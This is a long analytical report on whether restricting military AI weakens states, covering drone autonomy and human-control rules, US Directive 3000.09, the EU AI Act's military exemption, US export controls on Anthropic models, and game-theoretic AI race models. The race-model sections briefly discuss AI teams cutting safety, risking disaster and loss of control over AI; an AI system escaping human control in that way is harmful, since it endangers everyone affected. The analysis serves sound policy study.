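Many air attacks are slower than that. In October 2025, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities, by CSIS's count, or roughly 170 a day. Shaheds are propeller-driven and usually slow enough for a person to approve each interception. The defenders' problem is that they need many interceptors and each one is hard to steer into a small moving object. Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* reports that Ukraine made the autonomy of interceptor drones a priority for 2026, and that dozens of companies are working on terminal guidance. The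 interceptors' targets carry no people, so misidentifying a target would usually matter less than it does on the ground, unless the interceptor mistakes a friendly aircraft for a drone.

### Too many drones to steer

CSIS estimates that each FPV drone strike takes three to six people, so sending 100 drones at once would take 300 to 600. Most of that work is flying, watching sensors and preparing explosives. Deciding whether to attack takes the commander much less time. Software that flies the drones could therefore save most of the labour while a person still approves each target.

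One American drone, the Altius, apparently works this way already. It can recognise and track targets by itself and coordinate with other drones. The defence company Anduril, which makes it, advertises teams of these drones under a single operator. But the operator must still approve or abort each attack, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive that Just Security cites.

This stops working when many drones find targets in the same few seconds, or when they have to adapt to each other's moves faster than anyone can follow. Scharre compares such fighting to a football match with 100 players a side and 50 balls. Armies divide soldiers into squads, platoons and companies because no commander can give orders to 10,000 people individually, but a swarm of drones could coordinate without such a hierarchy. Requiring separate approvals would give up most of that benefit. However,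 Scharre expects swarms like this to emerge over the next several decades, and said that drones in Ukraine were mostly under remote control and didn't cooperate. Terminal guidance, by contrast, already provides a visible advantage at the front.

### Which form of human control costs most?

People who call for "human control" can mean that a person approves each target, that a person approves a class of targets within a certain area, or that a person can call off an attack after it has begun. Each kind of drone in the table above corresponds to a form of control, so the table can serve as a rough guide to what a military gives up by requiring each form.

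A rule that a human must approve each target still allows terminal guidance, because the pilot decides while the link works and the drone only carries out the decision. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones could correct their course after losing the signal. The rule would barely hinder Ukraine at the jammed front, where pilots can usually see a target before they lose contact. It would be a much greater hindrance beyond radio range, and it may be unworkable against a salvo of fast missiles.

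A commander who approves a class of target and an area might allow a weapon to attack any radar that transmits inside a given valley during the next two hours. Israel's Harpy drone, which hunts radars, has been able to work roughly like this since the early 1990s. It needs no communications link after launch, so this form of control reduces military effectiveness the least, but it shifts the risk to anyone else in the valley. A radar is fairly easy to define as a target because it transmits, but "any armed man" would be much harder for software to recognise and for a commander to approve responsibly.

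Requiring that an operator be able to abort an attack is the mildest demand on a warship, where the operator sits a few metres from the switch, but it may be the most burdensome one over a jammed trench. If the law requires that the operator be able to stop the attack at any moment until impact, the drone needs a working link until impact and must break off whenever the link fails. The army would then be back to using 5.6 drones per hit instead of 2.2. A small change in the wording would avoid this. The rule could require the power to abort only while the link lasts, and an onboard timer and map boundary for the rest of the flight.

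When events move fast, an abort button also protects people less than it seems to. Someone watching a system fire at six apparent missiles in 50 seconds can switch it off, but is unlikely to notice in time that the fourth is a friendly aircraft.

So premise 2, that a restriction would reduce or delay capability, can't be judged in general, even for a single phrase such as "human control". A legislature could require human approval of each target in attacks on the ground with a modest loss of capability today, but the same requirement for ships' missile defences would cause an enormous loss.

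### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy already makes many of these distinctions. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current published version of Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control, so a person does not have to approve each shot.

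The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more instructions. An onboard timer and map boundary could presumably meet this requirement without a radio link. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and in practice those conditions should include jamming.

The directive's senior review has large exceptions. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, don't need it, and this group includes weapons with ordinary terminal guidance. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks don't need it either, as long as they aim at objects rather than people. So the directive's most burdensome procedure doesn't apply to the two uses of autonomy with the strongest military case.

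The review seems to have delayed very little in its early years. The policy dates from 2012, and in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. That may be because nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or because the Pentagon had granted waivers. Developers may also have avoided designs that would trigger the process, in which case the review held back some weapons in a way that approval records couldn't show.

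The wording leaves some hard cases open. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the example of a swarm launched at a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. It isn't clear whether the original approval allows the drones to hunt the tanks one by one. If it does, "approval of each target" is close to approval of a class of target within an area.

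The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days.

Sources disagree about whether the directive's central requirement, human judgment, still holds. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 "apparently removed" it. Just Security still treated the requirement as in force in July, as did the Arms Control Association in its report on the Senate's attempt to write it into statute. Because the directive is policy, not statute, outsiders may struggle to tell whether the Pentagon has changed it.

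Loosening the rule could also have military disadvantages. In a letter to Hegseth in June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a rushed revision could lead to more friendly fire and more civilian deaths. An allied government might respond to an incident like this by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego added that this gives adversaries a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. He doesn't estimate how likely that is, but losing a well-placed air base would be much worse than losing a few dozen drones.

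### The American build-up

The Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons have grown quickly. In 2023 it launched Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap, AI-enabled autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep up with China. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that officials promised to keep humans in control, while outside experts expected people to end up as supervisors.

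The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group, 240 times as much, though Congress decides how much to grant. The request is not a measure of spending on autonomy, because the group and a parallel programme, Drone Dominance, are buying drones in bulk, and a drone can depend entirely on its pilot.

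*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth also ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems in July 2026. The plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command followed on 30 September. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, a top-level headquarters that draws on several services. According to a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October.

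Analysts at CSIS doubt that buying drones is the hard part. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and connects them through Delta, battlefield software that volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map. In the United States, each service builds its own network and each manufacturer supplies its own control software. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Delta joins every drone, sensor and weapon in one network, unlike the fragmented American systems.

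The analysts mention that Russia is free of the ethical and regulatory limits that hold back the West, and they want the United States to start experimenting with more autonomy now. But repealing Directive 3000.09 would not fix either of the two structural problems they identify in the American effort, which are top-down planning and too much effort spent on connecting old equipment.

A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, which could attach conditions on human control. But according to the November memo, if Congress doesn't pass legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

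## How can a law on civilian AI weaken armed forces that are exempt from it?

A rule on human control applies to soldiers directly, so its military effects are fairly easy to trace. The main laws on civilian AI exempt the armed forces but can still affect them indirectly. Armies buy much of their AI from firms that also have civilian customers, and a law can change what those firms build, what they charge and whether they sell in a country at all. Premise 2, that a restriction would reduce or delay capability, may therefore be true even of a law that exempts the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act is a good test because it is broad and binding and has an explicit military exemption.

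### What the exemptions cover

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets conditions on "high-risk" ones, such as border control and hiring. It also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. According to *Article 2 Scope*, a copy of the current text on a compliance website, Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The exemption also covers software that isn't sold in the EU, as long as Europeans use its output only for those purposes. A German headquarters could therefore receive target lists from an American system without bringing that system under the Act.

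The difficult word is "exclusively", since a lot of software has several uses. The Act's preamble, in *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, distinguishes four situations:

| The supplier sells the system for | The buyer uses it for | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Military purposes only | Military purposes | No |
| Military purposes only | Civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily | Yes, and the user must make sure the system complies |
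| Military and civilian purposes | Either | Yes, and the supplier must comply, but armed forces remain free to use the system |
| Civilian purposes only | Military purposes | Not to the military use |

Suppose an army lends its drone-video software to a rescue service for a week after a flood. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify says in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) that the EU's AI Act applies even when the civilian use is brief. The rescue service would have to check that the software complied, and might decide not to use it. The army could still use the same software in a war.

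A less obvious gap in the exemption is that it names only AI "systems", whereas the Act's exclusions for scientific research and for testing before release name both systems and "models". A model is the underlying AI, such as Claude, and a system is a product built around it. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe therefore has to meet the duties on models even if some of its customers are armies. It's less clear whether those duties would apply to a developer that sold a model only to defence ministries. That developer could cite another sentence in Article 2(3), which protects the member states' powers over national security.

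The line between national security and ordinary policing may be a bigger problem. A post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, warns that the two are hard to tell apart in practice, and that other laws or a future court ruling could narrow the exemption. This matters to armies because soldiers and counter-terrorism police often want similar tools.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has a convention on AI with a simpler clause. The convention excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely, according to the text in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The European Commission (2025) attributes this exclusion to the Council of Europe's founding statute. The convention is slightly stricter on national security, where governments need not apply it but are still expected to respect international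 law, including human rights.

### From a civilian rule to the army

Deborah Cheverton, who spent fifteen years at the British Ministry of Defence, tries to map the indirect effects of civilian AI law on armed forces in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. She argues that armed forces cannot rely on exemptions alone. PrimerAI, an AI company, sponsored the report, which is a reason for some caution, although Cheverton also urges armed forces to adopt several kinds of civilian standard. A bigger limitation is that the report documents what the laws say but offers mostly conjecture about how they affect armed forces, describing nearly every effect as something that "could" happen.

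The law would most directly affect the general-purpose models that armed forces can buy. As Cheverton explains, a developer that sells one in Europe must document it, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have stricter duties. If the developer complies, the army gets the same model as before, perhaps with better documentation. If it finds the duties too burdensome, it might release the model late in Europe, remove features or not release it there at all. The exemption lets an army use a model but doesn't oblige anyone to supply it, and a developer may not want to set up a separate service for one defence ministry. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their public release, so it evidently thinks even a short delay matters.

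Cheverton gives one real case of a company holding back a product. In 2024, Apple did not release its new AI features to users in the EU. Apple said the reason was the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, rather than the AI Act. The case shows that European rules, possibly including ones not written for AI, can delay an AI product, but it is weak evidence about military software.

A civilian law could also affect armed forces through the supply of data and skilled people. Privacy and copyright laws can limit what a firm may use to train a model, and the AI Act expressly leaves data-protection law in force. A contractor that wants a million photographs of faces might have to collect them under civilian rules even if its only customer is an army. The effect on the supply of engineers is harder to predict. Cheverton suggests that regulation could change which skills are available and which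 problems engineers want to work on. It could drive engineers abroad, but a strict civilian law could also make exempt military work more attractive to those who stay. Engineers' preferences can matter without any law, as when protests by Google's employees led the company to leave Project Maven.

Compliance costs could hurt an army most by driving its suppliers out of the civilian market. Suppose a firm spends €10 million developing software that finds a particular person in video footage, and police forces and an army each cover half the cost. Police use can count as high-risk under the AI Act, so suppose that compliance costs the firm another €1 million. If the firm charges this to the police, the army still pays €5 million. If both share it equally, the army pays €5.5 million, which is 10% more. But if the firm stops selling to the police because of the added cost, the army has to cover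 the whole €10 million, twice what it paid before. Cheverton raises the same concern about economies of scale but doesn't estimate the effect.

Legal liability is probably a weaker route. In combat, the law of armed conflict applies instead of domestic AI law. Away from combat, a court might apply civilian law to software such as a military hospital's diagnostic tool or a program that schedules aircraft repairs. Suppliers who feared lawsuits could then raise their prices or refuse the contract. Cheverton treats this as something to watch.

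The effects on cooperation between allies could be more serious. An air-defence model would learn more from several countries' radar recordings than from one country's, so a law that made sharing them harder could leave every partner with a worse model. Cheverton documents uncertainty about transatlantic data transfers, including a large risk that the EU's highest court will strike down an existing arrangement on privacy grounds. But privacy law concerns personal data, and a radar track of a missile contains none. The problem is greater for intelligence work that uses personal data, such as matching faces or phone records.

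One of the report's warnings is that a public register might leave out a military tool but list the commercial model it is built on, and that listing could help a foreign intelligence service work out what to attack.

Civilian rules can also help armed forces. Cheverton recommends that they align their technical standards with civilian ones and borrow civilian tools for assessing risk and safety, because this would save time and money. For example, military drones have to share airspace with airliners, and a common safety standard would make that easier. So the indirect effect of a civilian law on military capability may be positive, and anyone who counts only compliance costs would miss this.

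### Why armies don't build their own

All this would matter less if armed forces could make their own frontier models. The obstacle is the cost, mostly of data centres and chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $52.5 billion for 2024 and has spent considerably more since. The Pentagon's 2027 request for Maven and a related system is $2.3 billion, less than a twentieth of Alphabet's 2024 figure. European military projects are far smaller. Besliu describes FaRADAI, an EU-funded project on AI for military settings where data is scarce, which has €18 million, about what Alphabet spent every three to four hours in 2024.

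The comparison is rough because Alphabet's data centres also run its search engine, YouTube and services for other companies, and FaRADAI is one project, not Europe's whole budget for military AI. The United States could probably afford to build a frontier model for its armed forces, since the Pentagon has asked for $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group. But it would have to recruit researchers as well as buy chips, and it couldn't share the cost with hundreds of millions of civilian users. Building one alone isn't realistic for a country like Denmark or Poland.

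A military exemption protects an army much better against some restrictions than others. The AI Act regulates the sale and use of models that firms have already decided to build, and its exclusion for research and testing lets them experiment before release, so a military exemption from it could give an army nearly complete protection. A pause on frontier development would stop firms from building new models. The same exemption could then be nearly worthless, because the army could legally use a new model but would have none to buy unless the state paid for its development.

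### If the army buys from abroad

A state whose laws discourage its own developers can still buy foreign models for its armed forces. Most of Europe already does something like this, though not necessarily because of its laws. Fortune (2026) describes France's Mistral as the exception among European developers, but Mistral's models lag behind the American ones. Buying from abroad is cheap and gives a small country access to some of the best models in the world, but a foreign government can cut off the supply.

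On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees who weren't citizens. Anthropic responded by disabling the models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. According to *Shifting the Narrative*, published in the newsletter Defense Brief, the order made no exception for Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, America's closest intelligence partners.

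The cut-off did less harm than it might have. Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The United States lifted the order within about five weeks. A planning staff that used an older model to summarise documents would hardly have noticed. The loss was probably greatest in cyber defence. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the two models as tools that find and fix flaws in software. A defender who loses such a tool for five weeks in peacetime can catch up later, but in a war an attacker might use the flaws first.

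In a longer cut-off, the software an army could still use would depend on where it runs. A model on the supplier's servers stops when the supplier turns it off, but a copy on the army's own computers can keep running. Without updates, that copy would gradually fall behind, and a licence might forbid its use. Replacing a model also takes time. Even with American suppliers, the Pentagon could not immediately switch from Claude to another model on its classified networks.

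European governments were uneasy about American technology well before June 2026. Fortune traces much of the worry to President Trump's second term, which began in January 2025 and brought unexpected tariffs and a demand that Denmark hand over Greenland. Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public-sector systems off Microsoft, and the European Parliament had replaced Google with Qwant, a French search engine. The Defense Brief reports that European defence leaders had spent about two years planning for a cut-off.

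The order drew much more attention to the subject. The European Commission called the order another example of why Europe needs technological sovereignty, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) recounts that politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of France's centrist Renaissance party, and Geert Wilders, on the Dutch far right, called for European alternatives. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, wrote in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that governments must make controlling such dependence a priority.

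Proposed remedies differ. Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). If that means only using European data centres, it would not have helped in June, because the American order applied to people by nationality, wherever the servers were. Moving the whole company might help, if the United States allowed it to leave. Res Publica's *Fable Follies Sharpen Europe’s Sovereignty Conundrum* recommends combining models from several suppliers instead of trying to become fully independent. For an army, at least one of those suppliers would have to be outside American control, since a single order could cover every American firm. But Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that European businesses are reluctant to buy local products that may be worse.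 Without business customers, a European supplier would struggle to pay for its next model.

The strongest version of the case against a law like the AI Act is that it could help leave Europe without a good supplier of its own. An exempt army loses little at first, because it can buy American systems, but it could be badly weakened if the Americans stopped selling them. This argument depends on whether the law is really what holds European suppliers back.

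### How much of Europe's weakness comes from its rules?

Britain, which is outside the AI Act, offers a partial comparison. In mid-2025, Cheverton found that years of British policy papers on AI had produced no new laws. Yet according to Fortune (2026), British hospitals, companies and researchers lost access to the Anthropic models on the same day as everyone else. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed a British approach that put safety ahead of building AI capacity. His explanation fits poorly with the lack of legislation, though official attitudes can also discourage investors. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, concluded more broadly that Britain's security and defence depend most on how capable its AI is.

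If the AI Act were the main cause of dependence on American models, Britain, which is outside it, should have been noticeably less dependent than EU countries, but it wasn't. This is weak evidence because Britain is only one country and differs from the EU in other ways, such as the size of its market. It also kept privacy rules much like the EU's when it left.

The Act's early drafts regulated AI according to its use, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models only after the success of ChatGPT in late 2022. Those rules may have made it harder for Europe to catch up, but they can't have created the American lead in chatbots, because that lead already existed.

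The Act's heaviest duties, those on high-risk systems, don't apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It left the military exemption unchanged and did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which are the most likely to affect what an army can buy.

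Firms can still lose money on a rule before it takes effect, because they have to prepare for it. In the same amendment, the European Union acknowledged a compliance burden "heavier than expected", which it attributed to late technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready. Small firms were in effect preparing without knowing what the standards would require. This is a real cost of regulation, but the EU could have avoided much of it by publishing the standards on time, without weakening the duties themselves. The amendment also simplifies quality-control requirements for start-ups and other small firms, which should help companies like the one in the police-and-army example.

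The amendment also gives some evidence of how quickly a legislature can undo a mistake. European data-protection authorities gave their opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026, and it became law on 27 July. That last stage alone took six months, even though the EU treated the matter as urgent. An army that lacked a supplier in a crisis would have to add those months to the time needed to build a model.

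Spending seems to explain more of the weakness than regulation does. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, said in January 2026 that Europe was "behind on investments" compared with the United States and China, as Besliu reported. Meanwhile, European defence firms were developing and deploying AI under the exemption. The critics Besliu interviewed mostly thought the exemption gave these firms too much freedom, and Gambula replied that military buyers already impose their own standards. This evidence doesn't rule out a burden on defence firms from the Act, especially as Besliu's article is about gaps in oversight. But repealing the Act would not give Europe more data centres, and the EU's 27 defence ministries would still place separate orders.

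The AI Act probably weakens European armed forces somewhat, mainly through its effect on small firms with both police and military customers, but so far this effect looks modest compared with those of capital and computing power. A better test will come after December 2027, when the rules for police and border systems start to apply. Companies such as Hensoldt and Indra develop AI for both military and civilian use, while others sell only to armies. If the Act does serious damage, the prices and delivery times of the mixed firms' military products should worsen relative to those of the purely military firms.

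## When does restricting alone cost a state capability as well as market share?

The AI Act seems to have weakened European armed forces only modestly so far. But a state's military strength matters relative to its rivals', so a modest loss could be serious if the rivals gave up nothing and the state couldn't recover in time. Premises 3 and 4 are that rivals won't match the restriction, and that the resulting gap matters and is hard to close. Simple models from political science and economics help to show what determines whether these premises hold, though they can't predict what China or the United States will do.

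### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why states that only want to be safe may still arm against each other. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but a navy that large could also raid Germany's coast and cut off its trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be for attack. No world government exists to enforce promises between states, and today's leaders can't bind their successors, so even a peaceful rival is a possible future threat.

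The dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence. A state that wants only safety may then have to build offensive forces, because defensive ones cost too much. Jervis asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether striking first gives an advantage. If it does, each side in a crisis has a reason to attack first. European governments believed in 1914 that striking first gave an advantage, but trench warfare soon showed they were wrong.

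It is also worse when nobody can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A line of forts can't invade anyone, so a state can build one without alarming its neighbours much. If a state's only useful weapons could also be used to invade, it can't protect itself this way, and its neighbours can't tell whether it is peaceful. However, Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that when defence has the advantage, every state buys defences, so buying them reveals little about a state's intentions.

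For a state considering a restriction, the most important part of the theory is how much it would lose if it alone held back. Jervis thinks fear of that loss drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does.

### How AI does on both tests

It isn't clear whether AI helps attack or defence more. On land, cheap guided drones plausibly favour the defender, because attacking troops have to move in the open. In the air, guidance software helps long-range drones reach cities and helps interceptors hit those drones. Early verdicts on new weapons are also unreliable. Jervis recalls that the first studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war concluded that $20,000 missiles had given defenders the advantage over tanks and aircraft, but that later studies cast doubt on this. Later studies could also cast doubt on the lessons now drawn from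 Ukraine.

Targeting software may well give an advantage to whoever strikes first. The attacker chooses the date and can prepare a target list in advance, as American planners presumably did before the heavy first day of strikes on Iran, whereas the defender must find targets while under attack.

In cyber operations, a defender's advantage may not last. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much an extra unit of AI helps each side. Defenders may start ahead, but attackers can also use AI to weaken existing defences, for example by learning to fool an automated filter. The more a defender relies on AI, the more an attacker gains from doing so.

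Nuclear weapons reduce the danger for the largest powers. Jervis argues that they work much like a strong defence, because an attacker can expect to be destroyed in return. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI is unlikely to change this. A first strike would have to destroy almost every enemy weapon on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal, and the defender could respond by using decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks.

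AI does worse on the second test. A warship's automatic defences stay with the ship, but the software that steers an interceptor into a drone could, with some changes, steer a drone into a truck. Data centres are even harder to classify. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, doubts that anyone could tell from outside signals alone whether one is doing civilian or military work. A rival that can't tell the difference may treat any large AI programme as a threat, even one intended only for the economy.

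### Two games

Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrict a military use of AI. The table shows how good each outcome is for one state's security, and the other state faces the same numbers.

| The state's choice | Rival restricts | Rival does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 3 | 0 |
| Don't restrict | 4 in the first game, 2 in the second | 1 |

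The game with the 4 is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the rival restricts, the state gets 4 by not restricting and 3 by restricting. If the rival doesn't restrict, the state gets 1 by not restricting and 0 by restricting. Either way, the state does better by not restricting. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both restricted.

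Now suppose the unrestricted weapons are unreliable, so that having them alone is worth only 2. This is a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to run after a rabbit. If *p* is the chance that the rival restricts, the state can expect:

- from restricting: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- from not restricting: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Restricting is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above 50%. At 60%, the state can expect 1.8 from restricting and 1.6 from not restricting. At 40%, it can expect 1.2 from restricting and 1.4 from not restricting, so it should not restrict.

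A state that restricts alone gets 0 in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, but its rival responds differently once it sees the restriction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rival stays unrestricted because it gets 4 that way and only 3 if it follows. Following is the better choice in the Stag Hunt, where it gets the rival 3 instead of 2. A state that goes first in the Stag Hunt would therefore lose capability only until the rival followed, assuming the rival could check that the restriction was real.

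Which game two states are in depends partly on how much an unmatched weapon is worth. The payoff of 4 is about right if the weapon could win a war, but 2 may be closer if it often hits the wrong target. Tests and experience are needed to find out whether skipping safeguards makes weapons that much worse. The choice to restrict also depends on how badly a state fares if its rival doesn't. In the Stag Hunt, if allies or a nuclear deterrent raised that payoff from 0 to 0.5, restricting would be worthwhile once the rival was more than a third likely to restrict, and if they raised it above 1, the state should restrict whatever the rival did.

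Governments can also misread the game by leaving out one of the outcomes. In 1903 a British army officer, W. G. Nicholson, compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that Nicholson never considered what would happen if neither country built one.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive the same two games from more basic quantities. Two countries choose a normal or an accelerated programme. Whoever gets there first receives *A*, the other receives *B*, and if either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still comes first with probability *x*, which is below 0.5. They face a Prisoner's Dilemma when

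(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.2, that gain is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If the loss from danger is 1, both countries race. With a loss of 3, both would hold back if each could count on the other to do the same. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that shared dangers that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

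### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known race model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

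When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1, which is full safety. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, and *µ* is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. The chance rises to 80% if there are five teams, and falls to zero if there are two teams with half the enmity. A larger *µ* also reduces the danger, because teams then have less reason to cut corners.

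Disaster is more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. In the first example, the chance rises from 50% to 67% if both teams have this knowledge. A leader who knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut safety to stay ahead than one who doesn't. More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak, desperate team is then less likely to win.

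Every team cuts back on safety, and the most capable team still wins. But a team that refuses to do so on its own is less likely to win. In the two-team example with no information, if one team insisted on full safety while its rival stayed at a safety level of 0.5, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 12.5%. This argument against restricting alone assumes that safety slows a team down and benefits it only if it wins. That assumption is much less plausible for a targeting system that has to work in battle.

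### What newer models add

Some recent models nearly assume their conclusion. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses while its rival continues must become less secure. The formula leaves out accidents. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, racing for it would also risk a great-power war and loss of control over the AI. They argue that these risks make the race a problem of trust rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

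The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a rule for how likely a catastrophe must be before the race to superintelligence becomes a Stag Hunt. The chance must exceed 10% if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 50% if the two are equally large.

Abraham and colleagues argue that one state's restraint doesn't help when its rival keeps racing, because one accelerating country is enough to expose both to the full danger. They conclude that a country should always accelerate if it expects its rival to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models the danger as depending on how careful the winner was, so a cautious state reduces it whenever it wins. The paper assumes a 15% risk of disaster if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state does. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute,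 which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Their formulas give thresholds for two equal rivals competing for a winner-take-all prize, with little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. Both race if the harm from losing control would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each wants to pause only if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each is better off pausing whatever the other does.

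A clear leader can justify restraint much sooner. With a 90% chance of winning an even race, it should pause alone once the harm from losing control would be about as great as the value of winning. Its chance of winning would fall to about 67%, so it would give up capability but still be better off by its own standards. The laggard would keep racing until the harm reached about 3.7 times the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion".

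In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can continuously adjust their speed, and they reach a different view of secrecy from Armstrong and colleagues. Firms race when the danger is low and may either race or pace when it is intermediate. When it is high, only pacing is stable. A delay before a firm's progress becomes visible makes pacing harder, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The two results are compatible because they concern different situations. Knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to cut safety if it chooses its safety level only once, but firms that can respond to each other need to see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

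Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds time, which matters a great deal for premise 4. A follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. The time it takes is

(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *u*)

where *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and *u* is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If copying is about four times as fast as the follower's own research, a six-month lead gives the leader about twelve months before the follower draws level.

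A country with a lead in military AI has time to try a restriction and repeal it before rivals catch up, but a country that is already behind does not. The last stage of amending the EU's AI Act took six months. If repeal took as long, a country with a one-year lead would have to start within six months, or sooner if it also needed time to rebuild its capability.

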